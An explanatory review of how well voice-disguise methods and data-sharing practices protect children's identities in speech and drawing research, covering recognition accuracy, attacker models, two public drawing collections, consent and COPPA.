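A team with permission to record children may still want to disguise their voices before sharing the files. Several groups have recently tested how well computers recognise children by voice and how well disguises prevent this. The best disguises reduced the recognition software's accuracy almost to chance, but they also garbled many of the children's words, and the attackers in these tests made little effort to defeat the disguises.

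### How software recognises a speaker

A speaker-recognition program first turns a recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers. ECAPA-TDNN, the program used in most of the experiments on children, produces 192 numbers per recording, none of which has a simple meaning such as "high voice". Engineers train the program on many speakers until recordings of the same person give more similar lists than recordings of different people.

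To compare two lists, the program calculates their cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. It multiplies the numbers pair by pair, adds up the products and divides the total by the two lists' lengths multiplied together. A list's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. If the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give 12 + 12 = 24. Both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

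The program then reports the same speaker if the score is above a threshold and different speakers if it is below. Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*, explain for non-specialists that a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent. Near 0%, the program easily tells speakers apart, and at 50% it is guessing, so anyone trying to hide a voice wants a high EER.

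Suppose someone has an unnamed recording of a girl from a study, along with named recordings of 1,000 children, including her. A company with voice profiles or a school that records reading tests might hold such a collection. At an EER of 5%, the program has a 95% chance of listing the girl as a match, but it will also list about 50 other children (5% of 999). A searcher who knows her grade and accent could shorten that list. If one in five of the 50 is in her grade, ten remain, and if one in ten of those has her accent, only one other child remains. The searcher could also start with the highest-scoring matches.

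Young children are harder to recognise by voice than teenagers. In *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*, Shetty, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested 255 children reading aloud. Their basic system had an equal error rate (EER) of 13.2% in kindergarten, 9.6% in fourth grade and 4.4% in tenth grade. On a larger test with 993 children, a recogniser trained on adult speech had an EER of 16.8%, compared with 8.2% for one trained on 315 hours of MyST, the school corpus. Anyone who can download a large collection of children's speech can therefore build a better tool for recognising other children.

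### How software disguises a voice

One of the simplest disguises, the McAdams method, needs no trained model. The software cuts the recording into short slices and separates each one into the buzz of the vocal folds and the effect of the throat and mouth, which strengthen certain frequencies, called formants. The formants depend partly on the size and shape of the speaker's vocal tract. The software writes each formant as an angle φ between 0 and π, where π stands for the highest frequency in the recording, and replaces φ with φ^α. It then recombines the two parts.

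If α is 0.8 and the highest frequency is 8,000 hertz, a formant at 800 hertz moves up to about 1,010 hertz and one at 4,000 hertz moves down to about 3,650 hertz. Formants near 2,500 hertz stay where they are, because their angle is about 1 radian and any power of 1 is 1. The voice sounds different, but its pitch and rhythm do not change.

Neural methods generate new speech instead of bending the old. One of them, which builds on a speech recogniser, works as follows:

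1. The software measures how the child's pitch rises and falls.
2. A speech recogniser that has learned from adults converts the audio into features that describe the speech sounds.
3. The software replaces each set of features with the nearest entry in a fixed dictionary. This discards fine detail that could reveal the speaker.
4. It picks one of 247 adult voices at random.
5. A speech generator combines the pitch curve, the dictionary entries and the new voice into audio.

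The listener hears an adult voice saying the child's words with her intonation and timing. But if the recogniser in the second step misidentifies any of those words, the listener hears the wrong words.

### Adult methods on children's voices

Kulkarni, Teixeira and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s Voice Privacy*, tried six methods on three collections of children's speech. They used MyST, the Icelandic corpus Samrómur Children, and SpeechOcean762, in which Mandarin speakers read English sentences. For comparison, they ran four of the methods on LibriSpeech, a collection of adults reading audiobooks. They measured how well a recogniser could still match speakers (EER) and how many words a transcription program got wrong (word error rate, or WER). These are the results for MyST and for the adults:

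| Method | Children's EER | Children's WER | Adults' EER | Adults' WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 5.0% | 13.4% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| McAdams | 23.4% | 25.3% | 25.2% | 3.9% |
| Speech-recogniser features with a new adult voice | 47.8% | 27.4% | 49.5% | 5.3% |
| Phonetic transcription read by an artificial voice | 46.5% | 59.2% | 46.9% | 4.6% |
| Neural audio codec | 44.4% | 24.4% | 46.1% | 6.6% |
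| Replacing each slice with a similar one from an adult | 28.5% | 22.3% | – | – |
| The same, with a change of rhythm | 30.3% | 24.6% | – | – |

The methods hid the children's identities about as well as the adults', but distorted the children's words more. With the most protective method, software got more than one word in four wrong for the children and about one in nineteen for the adults. The word error rate roughly doubled for both groups, so part of the gap exists because transcription software makes more mistakes with children even when their voices aren't disguised. Phonetic transcription, by contrast, multiplied the children's errors by more than four and the adults' by less than two, probably because it makes a single guess at each speech sound and was built on adult speech.

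Kulkarni and colleagues considered the neural audio codec the best compromise. It stores speech as a series of code numbers, keeps the numbers that describe the words and generates the rest in another voice. A person might understand more of the disguised speech than the transcription program got right, so the word error rate (WER) may overstate how much harder the speech is to understand.

The methods failed on Icelandic, both in keeping the speech usable and in hiding the speaker. For speakers aged 12 to 16, phonetic transcription produced a WER of 104%, so the speech was useless to software, yet the EER reached only 33%. At that rate, a search of 1,000 voices would still have listed the right child about two times in three, along with some 330 others. Several parts of these systems were trained only on English, and a lab that wanted to disguise the voices in Samrómur Children would first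 have to rebuild them for Icelandic.

Another drawback is that most of the disguised children no longer sounded like children. Twelve listeners heard samples from SpeechOcean and judged 12% of the original speakers to be adults, compared with 73% after disguise by the codec and 90–95% after the other neural methods. This hardly matters for studying vocabulary, but it is a serious problem for an engineer who needs children's voices to train a recogniser for children.

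### Disguises that still sound like a child

Teachers who check a pupil's reading need to hear where she hesitates and how she stresses a sentence. In *Speaker Anonymization for Children's Oral Reading Assessment*, Dhar, Chetupalli and Rao (2026) therefore looked for a way to disguise a child's voice without changing these features. They used 150 recordings of Indian pupils aged 7 to 11, each lasting 10 to 50 seconds, and 150 short recordings of the SpeechOcean children, aged 6 to 10.

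Their preferred method first splits the speech into pitch, formants and breath noise. It then shifts the formants downwards, as if the child had a longer vocal tract, lowers the pitch by two or three semitones, and rebuilds the audio. Lowering a voice by two semitones multiplies its pitch by 2^(−2/12), or about 0.89, so 300 hertz becomes 267.

On the Indian recordings, this raised the EER from 0% to 24.4% and slightly reduced the WER, from 16.4% to 15.8%. The lower voices may have been easier for software trained mostly on adult speech. The codec reached an EER of 47.9% but raised the WER to 42.5%. It also preserved little of the intonation, with a correlation of 0.12 between the original and disguised pitch curves, compared with 0.96 for the simpler method. A reading test based on the codec's output would often count the software's mistakes as the child's.

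Dhar and colleagues also asked 12 people to listen to a child's original voice and pick the same child from three disguised samples. When the samples were not disguised, they were always right. With the formant and pitch shift on the Indian recordings, they gave 4 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, and 18 times they could not say. Those who guessed did no better than chance, even though the software could still often match the voices. With the codec, nobody made a guess.

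Tushar and colleagues adapted the neural approach to children. They used MyST to retrain both the part that extracts speech sounds and the part that generates audio, and replaced the adult voices with 16 artificial child voices. On MyST pupils outside the training data, the adaptation raised the EER from 43.8% to 45.1% and lowered the WER from 17.3% to 16.6%, about two points above the WER of the original speech. Retraining only one of the two parts made both figures worse. Listeners also heard the voice as a child's more consistently after the full adaptation.

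The gains did not carry over to the younger SpeechOcean children. The adapted system had a WER of 43.4% on their speech, slightly higher than before adaptation and far above the 27.3% for the original recordings. These children have Mandarin accents, which are rare in MyST.

Overlapping speech remains a bigger problem. In the mixed-voice tests by Tushar and colleagues, the word error rate without overlap was 19% for two adults, 43% for a child with an adult and 62% for two children. With 80% overlap, it reached 82% for two children. The equal error rate stayed fairly steady throughout, so the method still hid the speakers, but it lost most of what pairs of children said. A recording of pupils working in pairs would be of little use after this treatment.

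### Why the same recordings give different starting points

Before the voices were disguised, the equal error rate (EER) on MyST was 5.0% in one study and 15.4% in another. For the youngest SpeechOcean group, the three teams reported 4.7%, 9.7% and 4.3%. Since the children were the same, the differences must come from how the teams ran their tests.

An EER depends on which pairs of recordings the program has to compare. Kulkarni and colleagues averaged several recordings of each child into one template, which evens out a cough or an odd sentence. For SpeechOcean, they also included adults among the non-matching speakers, and adults are easy to tell from children. Dhar and colleagues used the same ten children but compared single recordings, and all the speakers were children. This task is harder, so the error rate was higher. The gap on MyST probably has a similar cause, because individual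 answers are often short.

The 0% for the Indian recordings comes from how the test paired them. It compared each of the 150 recordings with all 150, including itself, which makes 22,500 pairs. Of these, 226 count as the same child, and 150 of those pair a recording with itself, which a program can hardly get wrong. There were few other same-child pairs because most of the children had only one recording. In the disguised test, the attacker also often had the original of the disguised recording, which a real attacker would rarely have.

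Readers should therefore compare EERs before and after a disguise within one study rather than rank methods across studies. Research teams could help by publishing their lists of pairs.

### How much the attacker knows

A disguise is only as good as the attack it has survived. Researchers distinguish attackers by how they respond to it:

- An **ignorant attacker** does not realise that anyone has altered the recording, and compares it with ordinary recordings of the child.
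- A **lazy-informed attacker** knows the method and disguises the known recordings in the same way before comparing them, but uses an ordinary recogniser.
- A **retrained attacker** (the technical term is "semi-informed") also trains the recogniser on disguised speech, so that it learns which traces of the speaker survive.

Dhar and colleagues assumed the ignorant attacker. Tushar and colleagues in effect did the same, since they compared disguised recordings with originals, but they call for tests with stronger attackers. Kulkarni and colleagues assumed the lazy-informed attacker and warn that a stronger one might do better. None of the three teams retrained the recogniser.

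On MyST, the McAdams method had an EER of 42% against the ignorant attacker but only 23% against the lazy-informed one. The two tests used different pairs, which explains some of the gap. The pairs are unlikely to explain all of it, because the EER for undisguised voices was only about ten points higher in the ignorant-attacker test.

Tests on adult voices have clearly shown the effect of retraining since the first VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition for voice disguises, in 2020. Bonastre and colleagues describe a test on men's voices in which a disguise raised the EER from about 1% to 52%, apparently perfect protection. When the attacker retrained the recogniser on disguised speech, the EER fell to 10.7%. The result and the method are old, but a reader today could still overestimate how well a disguise protects children by relying on figures from a recogniser that was not retrained.

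Later disguises did better at first, but new attacks weakened them. In the 2024 competition, where every attacker retrained, the undisguised adult voices had an EER of 4.6%. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 teams entered 36 systems, six of which raised the EER to at least 40%. The organisers then invited others to attack seven of the disguises. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attackers cut the EERs by 25–44% of their earlier values. The best disguises still kept the EER above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection.

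The attacker for the 2026 competition is stronger again. It learned from about 9,000 hours of speech that software had converted from one voice to another, and then from the output of the particular disguise under attack. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, tested it on four of the methods that had seemed to protect children. Here are the EERs for adults reading audiobooks, beside those for the lazy-informed attacker:

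| Method | Lazy-informed attacker (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Retrained attacker (Miao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| McAdams | 25.2% | 4.7% |
| Speech-recogniser features with a new adult voice | 49.5% | 21.3% |
| Phonetic transcription read by an artificial voice | 46.9% | 16.9% |
| Neural audio codec | 46.1% | 14.3% |

The teams used different recognisers and pairs, so retraining may not explain the whole drop. But the McAdams method offered almost no protection against the stronger attacker. At an EER of 14.3%, a search of 1,000 voices would list the right person six times out of seven, and would also list about 143 other people.

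These numbers may not hold for children, whose voices are already harder to recognise. But an attacker could download a large corpus of children's speech, disguise it with a published method and retrain a recogniser on the result. Until someone has tested this attack, a team should not tell parents that a disguise makes their child unrecognisable.

The EER is an average, so even when it is good, some speakers may be easy to re-identify. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 5,000 speakers and found that most were either easy or hard to re-identify, with few in between. Which speakers were easy to re-identify changed with the disguise, the attacker and the amount of speech, and no single factor explained it. A team therefore cannot pick out the vulnerable children in advance and leave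 them out of the release.

The EER also describes an attacker who tolerates many false matches, but an attacker who wants to be sure can accept only the closest ones. *VoxGuard* (2025) reports that attackers with similar EERs can differ by orders of magnitude in how many people they identify this way. It also found that simple attacks recovered a speaker's gender and accent almost perfectly from disguised speech. Accent is one of the details that reduced 50 matches to one in the example of the 1,000 children.

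### Recognising a speaker from the words

Software could remove the original voice completely by transcribing the recording and having an artificial voice read out the transcript, so that none of the original pitch, timing or sound remained. Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Content Leakage in Librispeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, tested this on adults reading audiobooks, and a retrained attacker still achieved an EER of 34.8%. The text was the only remaining clue to the reader's identity, and each reader had usually read a different book. The easiest reader to identify was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899).

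That is partly a flaw in the test, because ordinary speech doesn't resemble the language of an economist from 1899. When the same team used spontaneous conversations between adults, the EER rose to between 43% and 46%, close to guessing, so one or two remarks from an ordinary conversation reveal little about who made them.

Longer recordings reveal more about who is speaking. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) kept the topic from giving the speaker away by using telephone calls by the same person on different subjects and calls by different people on the same subject. Their attack, adapted from software that recognises Reddit authors by their style, worked better when given more remarks from each speaker. In *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026), attacks that combined the disguised voice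 with its rhythm, melody and words did better than attacks that used only one of these.

None of these studies included children. The risk is probably lowest for the scripted sentences in the Icelandic corpus and highest for day-long home recordings, which contain thousands of remarks, some with family nicknames or a toddler's own word for his blanket. MyST lies in between, because each pupil spoke long enough to show habits of phrasing.

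Aggazzotti and colleagues suggest having a language model rewrite the transcript before the artificial voice reads it. Rewriting lowered the accuracy of the word-based attack to about chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model that a team can run on its own computer, did nearly as well as GPT-5, which would require sending the transcripts to another company. Rewriting can work for a study of which topics children raise with a chatbot, but it would ruin a study of how they learn grammar, because the model would turn "I goed home" into correct English.

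### Familiar listeners, growing voices and clones

The people most likely to recognise a child are those who know her, and no experiment has tested them. The listeners in the reading study were strangers who heard each voice for a few seconds. A teacher has heard her pupils for months and has to choose among 25 children, not 1,000. She also knows who stammers, who says "actually" in every sentence and who went to Portugal in the summer. Most disguises don't remove these clues. With the families' permission, researchers could fairly easily test whether teachers can name their own pupils in disguised recordings. A team that plans to publish recordings from one school should run this test first.

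Children's voices become harder to match over time, which gives children some protection that adults lack. Shetty and colleagues also studied eight children whom researchers had recorded every year from first to fourth grade. On these short clips, their basic system had EERs of 16–23% when it compared recordings from the same year and 23–40% when it compared recordings from different years. Their improved system lowered the cross-year EERs to 17–33%. Eight children are too few for precise figures, and matching second grade with third was harder than matching first grade with fourth, so the error did not rise steadily with the gap.

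A recording of a seven-year-old is therefore a poor way to identify her by voice at ten. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues more generally that a voice sample is not a fixed record of a person, because growth, illness and moving to another region all change how people speak. This weakens the FTC's argument that a child's voiceprint could identify her for life. But the software still matched the children's voices better than chance after three years, and it will improve. Growing up also doesn't protect her in the year after the recording, when her classmates still know exactly how she sounds.

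Voice cloning is a separate danger that the EER does not measure. If a strong disguise replaces the girl's voice with an artificial one, a cloning program trained on the result will copy the artificial voice. A weak disguise such as the McAdams method might not help, because anyone who knows α can reverse the shift by raising each angle to the power 1/α. The competition version picks α at random between 0.5 and 0.9 for each recording, so an attacker would have to try several values. None of the three studies of children tried to recover the original voice and clone it.

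Clones can also fool speaker recognition. In a 2019 test on adult voices that Bonastre and colleagues describe, the equal error rate rose from 2.5% to over 50% when the most effective artificial imitations replaced ordinary impostors. Other software could detect many of the fakes, but a smart speaker that recognises a child by voice may still let someone else use her profile.

### Alternatives to sharing the audio

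Many teams could avoid the problem by not releasing recordings at all. They have four main alternatives:

| What other researchers get | What they can study | What could still identify a child |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Vocabulary, grammar, topics | Names, stories and habits of speech |
| Acoustic features, such as average pitch or pauses | Voice development, fluency | Detailed measurements that preserve the voice or its rhythm |
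| Discrete speech units | Training of speech software | The words, and possibly pronunciation |
| Results from a secure server | Almost anything software can measure | Results or models that reveal too much |

Transcripts suit the school study with 60 children, once someone has removed names and revealing stories. They are less suitable for research on stammering or pronunciation, which ordinary spelling does not record.

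The more detailed acoustic features are, the more they reveal about a child's voice. A table of each child's average pitch and speaking rate reveals little if the groups are large. A spectrogram, or picture of the frequencies, reveals almost as much as the audio. Shetty and colleagues used a freely available program to turn children's spectrograms back into speech. They then used this speech to train their recogniser, which usually became better at matching children across years.

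Timing can also identify people. Franzreb and colleagues gave a recogniser only the order and duration of the speech sounds in undisguised recordings. The EER was 24% for the audiobook readers and 39% for the people in conversation. Without the durations, it rose to 30% and 42%. A team that shares such measurements should round the times or publish only averages.

Discrete speech units are a compromise between audio and text. Software divides the speech into tiny slices, compares each slice with a fixed set of typical sounds and stores only the number of the closest one. A word might become 17, 17, 402, 88. Engineers can train speech recognisers on these numbers, and Kulkarni and colleagues cite work by Dutta and others that explores this for preschool and school-aged children. The numbers leave out much of the voice, but they must preserve the words for a recogniser to work. The neural audio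 codec in the experiments above also starts from such units and turns them back into intelligible speech. A team should therefore remove names before making the units, and protect the units at least as carefully as transcripts.

With a secure server, as with the tool HomeBank is developing, other researchers never receive the audio. They send in a program and get the results after someone has checked them. The voices don't have to be disguised, so no accuracy is lost that way, and if a family withdraws, the team has to delete only its own copies. The checks have to be thorough, because a program could copy stretches of audio into its output, and a trained model may retain something of the voices. Running the server costs money for as long as the data are in use. Researchers also can't listen to a puzzling passage unless the team lets them hear it on the premises.

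For natural conversation between children, the secure server is the best choice if a team can afford it, because its operator can tighten the rules or switch it off as attackers improve. Someone who released recordings in 2020 with a disguise that scored 52% cannot call them back. Disguise is still worth adding as a second precaution, for example when assistants transcribe the recordings or teachers mark a reading test from another school, since those people have signed an agreement and have little reason to retrain a recogniser.

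## Two collections of children's drawings

Drawings are usually safer to share than recordings, because a researcher can paint over a written name without spoiling the rest of the picture. Two public collections contain more than 200,000 of them. Researchers at Stanford University gathered one at a touchscreen in a children's museum, and Meta gathered the other through a website that animates drawings, many of them by children.

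### A drawing station in a museum

Long, Fan and colleagues (2024) published 37,770 drawings from 8,084 sessions with children aged 2 to 10 in *Parallel developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings*. The children drew on a touchscreen at the Children's Discovery Museum of San Jose, California, according to Stanford University's *Children's drawing and drawing recognition abilities change throughout childhood* (2024). In a video, the psychologist Bria Long asked each child to draw something, such as a rabbit or a couch, and the child had 30 seconds to draw it with a fingertip. The researchers wanted to know why older children's drawings are easier to recognise. Better hand control explained part of the difference, but age still mattered among children who traced shapes equally well.

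Stanford's ethics board approved the study. The station's first screen showed what the paper calls a "waiver of consent form", which parents completed, and asked for the child's age in years but no other personal details. The form's name is confusing because ethics boards, not parents, grant waivers. A board can let a team skip asking parents for consent, or only skip collecting their signatures, and the paper does not say which happened here.

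No researcher was present to see who filled in the form. Some drawings by supposed two-year-olds were suspiciously good, so the team began asking whether anyone else had drawn during the session. In 719 of the next 11,797 sessions, the answer was yes. The true number was probably higher, because when the researchers watched the station, most parents skipped this question while they talked to other adults or looked after a sibling. Some may have been just as distracted when they reached the form. Children could still leave easily, since the screen always had a stop button.

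In *Why Do We Get Better At Drawing As We Get Older?*, an article for the museum's visitors, Shastry explains that the station saved every stroke, not just the finished picture. The researchers used the strokes to estimate how much effort a child had made, and paid adults to label what each stroke stood for, such as an ear or a tail.

Before publication, the team removed blank pages, pure scribbles, drawings that contained words and sessions with reported interference. It wanted to exclude children who were not following the instructions, but removing drawings with words also removed written names. By then, strangers had already seen many of the drawings. The team had recruited 390 people online to pick out invalid drawings, and at least two people viewed each drawing that was checked. Other children also saw some of the drawings in a game at the same station, where they guessed what each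 one showed. A consent form for a similar project should tell parents about both audiences.

According to the paper's data statement, all the filtered drawings are available on an open research site, and the statement lists no conditions on their use. The sessions were anonymous, so if a child both drew and guessed, the researchers cannot link her drawings to her guesses. This protects the children, but a mother who later changes her mind would have to recognise her son's drawing of a couch among hundreds of others.

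### A website that makes drawings dance

In December 2021, Meta's *Using AI to Animate Children’s Drawings* (2021) invited parents to upload a child's drawing of a person so that software could make the figure dance, skip or jump. *First-of-its-kind open source project brings your animated drawings to life* (Smith, 2023) explains that the site asked parents whether Meta could keep the image for research because the software needed many more examples than existing collections could supply. Parents who refused could still use everything on the site. The team hoped for 10,000 drawings and within a few months had permission to use more than 1.6 million images.

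Meta followed good practice by asking separately and not penalising a refusal, but what parents thought they were agreeing to is less clear. At the launch, Meta said that a donated drawing would help teach its AI model, and that it hoped to release a dataset later. Engadget's *Meta has open-sourced an AI project that turns your doodles into animations* also says the request was for training Meta's models, whereas Smith calls the purpose "future research". WaytoAGI's *Animated Drawings* reposts what appears to be the site's own introduction, which refers to contributing the image to a public dataset. A father who wants to help Meta improve an animation tool has not necessarily agreed to let anyone download his daughter's picture. If the wording changed over time, Meta should have published only drawings donated by people who had seen the broader version.

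The person who answered the site's question about research may not have been a parent. The site addressed parents and guardians but required no account. HCPS's *What is Animated Drawings?*, a school system's resource page, recommends the tool for all levels from pre-kindergarten up and sends students directly to the website, so a pupil working alone could have answered the question.

According to the reposted introduction, Meta collected nothing that identified the parent or child. It did collect technical details about the browser or device, partly through cookies, to run the site and analyse how people used it. It promised to delete undonated images after "a short period of time", which it did not define. The published collection includes each image, a box around the figure, its outline and the positions of its joints. Meta's *A new, unique AI dataset for animating amateur drawings* (2023)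 lists no ages among the contents. Adults could also upload their own drawings, so the number of children among the artists is unknown.

People uploaded 6.7 million images, including company logos, pets and stuffed animals. Software grouped similar images so that the team could remove unsuitable ones, such as photographs of real people. A contractor's staff then checked that each remaining image was a freehand drawing on paper with at least one whole human-like figure. They rejected private or vulgar content and characters protected by intellectual property. They also rejected drawings with words in languages other than English, because most of the reviewers could not tell whether the words were inappropriate. This probably removed some names and addresses, but it also excluded drawings by many children who write in other languages. Reviewers would have kept or rejected a drawing labeled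 "Emma, age 6" depending on what they considered private.

Meta released nearly 180,000 drawings in April 2023, less than 3% of the uploads. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the accompanying code under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. A licence for code does not automatically cover images published with it, so anyone reusing the drawings should check which terms apply.

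### How a drawing can identify a child

A child's drawing, or a photograph of it, can contain identifying information. The child's signature may include her surname or class. A photograph can also show a school certificate on the wall behind the drawing or a brother's face at the edge of the table. Meta describes background objects, creases and shadows as a useful feature of its collection because they make the images realistic. A phone may also store the time, its model and the exact location in the image file, which are not visible in the picture.

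A drawing can also identify a child if someone has a copy with her name on it. Her teacher may have pinned it up in the corridor, or her mother may have posted it online. Meta's site let people share finished animations on Facebook, and many did. Anyone who finds the same drawing in the dataset and on a mother's page knows whose child probably drew it. This risk is inferred from how the site worked, but finding a match would take only ordinary image-matching software. The dataset would then fail the European data protection board's linkage check, even though Meta published no names with the drawings.

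The subject of a drawing can be enough to identify a child to people who know the family. If a boy draws his two mothers, his baby sister and a three-legged dog, his classmates will recognise them. A recording of the child explaining the drawing adds to the risk. In the school study with 60 children, a girl's picture of a robot may reveal nothing by itself, but someone who reads the transcript with the same code number learns that the robot lives in her dad's new flat.

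Dates can also make a child's drawings easier to find. The San Jose collection averages about 900 sessions for each year of age, so a neighbour who knows that a six-year-old used the station could not find her drawings from her age alone. If a similar collection also gave the day, and only three six-year-olds drew on the day she did, a neighbour who knew the day would have just three sessions to look through.

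The idea that software could recognise a child by her style or strokes is more speculative. Long and colleagues studied what children drew and did not test whether a computer could tell the children apart. Their most relevant result is that children's scores for tracing two shapes, which they did before they started drawing, had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Something about how a child traced therefore carried over from one shape to the other, but part of that was probably age, and hundreds of children would have had similar scores.

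Signature-checking software can recognise adults by the order and speed of their pen strokes, which become habitual after thousands of signatures. A five-year-old drawing a couch for the first time has no such habit. Children's drawing also changes quickly, which should make old files harder to match with new ones. A girl who draws the same winged cat on everything may be easier to identify, and her friends would recognise the cat without software.

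### Drawings and avatars under COPPA

COPPA does not list drawings as personal information. As with a transcript, it covers a drawing if a company collects it online from a child and combines it with an identifier on its list. In practice this probably means the following:

| What the company collects from the child | Is it personal information? |
|---|---|
| A drawing of a cat, with no name, account or other identifier | No |
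| The same drawing with only a first name in the corner | Probably not, because the rule lists a first and last name together |
| The same drawing, saved in an account with her e-mail address | Yes, because the company has combined it with an identifier |
| A photograph of her holding up the drawing | Yes, because a photograph of a child counts by itself |
| A record of her strokes | Only if it is combined with an identifier or could be used to recognise her automatically |

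The last row depends on how the FTC defines biometric identifiers. One commenter asked the agency to include typing patterns and mouse movements. The final rule does not name them, but its list of identifiers is not exhaustive. If someone built software that reliably recognised children by their strokes, companies that keep stroke files could be holding biometric data.

The FTC's 2025 discussion of avatars, the figures that represent people in games and apps, is a useful comparison. The agency had asked whether an avatar based on a child's photograph should count as personal information even if the company never received the photograph. State attorneys general said it should, because someone might reconstruct the child's features from the avatar. Most commenters disagreed, arguing that avatars are often temporary and hide what a child looks like, much as blurring a face does, and the FTC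 already lets companies post children's photographs if they blur the faces first.

The FTC did not add avatars to the list. It lacked evidence that they identify individuals, and it thought companies would struggle to tell whether an avatar came from a real child's picture, especially now that AI can generate realistic ones. But it confirmed that an avatar becomes personal information when a company collects it online from a child and combines it with a listed identifier.

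Much of this applies to drawings too. A company that receives a picture of a girl with red hair cannot tell whether the artist drew herself, her cousin or a princess. A child can change her avatar, however, but not a drawing that others have downloaded. The paper original may also still be hanging in her classroom with her name under it.

COPPA probably did not govern the San Jose station, which university researchers ran in a museum. Meta is a commercial company, but the law covers information collected from children, so it would not cover a drawing that a parent uploaded. If a pupil uploaded it, coverage would depend on whether the site was directed to children and whether Meta combined the picture with an identifier such as a cookie number. Some companies wanted the FTC to exempt information that they combine only with such numbers and use only to run a service, but the FTC left the wording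 unchanged.

The GDPR has no such list, so a published drawing without a name may still be personal data if a teacher is likely to see it and recognise whose it is.

### Credit, copyright and the original

A seven-year-old who is proud of her picture may want her name under it, even though the form her father signed says that nobody will publish her name. Read, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Child Centred Ethics (CCE)*, argue that ethics forms are written from an adult's perspective and focus on the institution's risks, neglecting the child. They reviewed 90 papers on ethics in computing research with children and used practical advice from 26 of them to build a framework for researchers. It covers assent, anonymity, children's contributions and reporting the results back to children.

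Researchers can give credit without putting names in the dataset. They could exhibit drawings at school with the artists' names and leave those drawings out of the public release, because a visitor's photograph of the labels would otherwise reveal who drew them. A child could also choose a pen name. It should be new, since some commenters told the FTC that people often reuse screen names, which lets others link their activity on different platforms. If a child still wants her real name in a publication, the team should ask her parents and explain to her that she can't take it back later. The team may sometimes be right to refuse, but it should tell her why.

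In the US and most other countries, a child who makes an original drawing owns the copyright from the start. It normally lasts until 70 years after her death. Giving the drawing to a researcher does not transfer the copyright, and a parent's permission for research is not necessarily a licence to publish. A team can ask for the licence in a separate sentence: "The drawing still belongs to your child, but you agree that we may print copies of it in our articles and share them with other researchers." A licence for any purpose, including merchandise, would be hard to justify. Copyright can protect a monster that a child invented, as well as the characters belonging to other people that Meta's reviewers took care to remove.

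Children often want to take their drawings home. In the invented school study, the researcher asks whether she may keep the picture, but she could scan it and return it the same day. A scan is enough for nearly all AI research. If a study needs the paper itself, for example to measure how hard children press, the researcher should tell the child before the drawing starts, and the child could make a second picture to keep.

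### Reading too much into a picture

A drawing of a large man hitting a small figure may show something that happened at home, or a scene from a film. A researcher who sees it should say "Tell me about your picture", write down the child's words and avoid suggesting an answer. The person responsible for child protection at the school can then decide what to do, subject to any legal duty to report. Researchers should not investigate by themselves or ask a chatbot to judge what happened.

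Anonymous collection makes it almost impossible to help a child whose drawing is worrying. If such a drawing had turned up in the San Jose collection, the team would have known the child's age and session but not who the child was. This isn't reason enough for every museum to collect names, since most of the children drew couches and cups on request. But a project that asks children to draw their families or their fears needs a way to reach them, at least until someone has looked at the drawings, and should tell any outside reviewers whom to alert.

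Feelings are much harder to read from a drawing than many adults assume. *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment* notes that clinicians have long used drawings to diagnose problems with vision and attention, such as spatial neglect, in which a patient ignores one side of space. It also mentions systematic differences in how people with autism or schizophrenia draw, but differences between groups can be useless for judging one child.

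Suppose 30 of 1,000 children have some condition, and 30% of those with it draw people without hands, compared with 10% of the other children. Then 9 children with the condition and 97 without it would leave out the hands. A teacher who treated missing hands as a warning sign would be wrong about 11 times out of 12.

Many ordinary things also affect a drawing. In San Jose, tracing skill predicted how recognisable a drawing was about as well as age did, so a distorted figure may only mean that a child has trouble controlling her finger. All the children were visitors to one museum, and Long and colleagues warn that ways of drawing differ between cultures, so the San Jose drawings would be a poor standard for judging a child in Nairobi.

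AI does not solve this problem. The image-recognition software in the museum study named the right object for 38.6% of a balanced set of drawings, compared with about 2% for guessing. Newer models may well do better. The researchers could check these answers because they knew what they had asked each child to draw, but they did not record how the children felt, so nobody can use the collection to test whether software reads moods correctly. Shastry assures parents that nobody judges the drawings for expression or style, but people who download them have not made that promise.

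A wrong guess can also keep affecting a child if a company saves it. One consumer group told the FTC that parents should be able to find and delete such assumptions when they could embarrass or stigmatise a child. The FTC replied that COPPA does not cover inferences drawn from sources other than the child. It did not rule out covering an inference that a company draws from the child's own picture and stores in her account.

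### Preparing drawings for sharing

For the 60 paper drawings in the school study, the team could proceed as follows:

1. Before the session, write a random code on a removable label and stick it to the back of the sheet. Do not number the sheets in the order of the class list.
2. Let the child write her name on the front if she wants to. It is her picture, and the team can cover the name in the copy.
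3. Scan the drawing on a flatbed scanner connected to a university computer. If only a camera is available, turn off location tagging and automatic cloud backup, and lay the sheet on a plain surface with nobody in view.
4. Check that the scan is legible, remove the label and give the drawing back.
5. Crop the image to the edges of the paper, or further in if something revealing remains. Save the result as a new file, because some programs keep the hidden part of a cropped image.
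6. Look for names, initials, addresses, phone numbers, school badges and writing that shows through from the back. Cover them with solid blocks of colour and export a flat image. Blurred writing is sometimes recoverable, and in some file formats a reader can simply move the block aside.
7. Strip the metadata from the new file, open it in a program that displays metadata to make sure, and name it with the random code only.
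8. Ask a second person to check every image. If the families have agreed, a teacher can also point out pictures that the whole school would recognise. The team should hold these back or share only a description.
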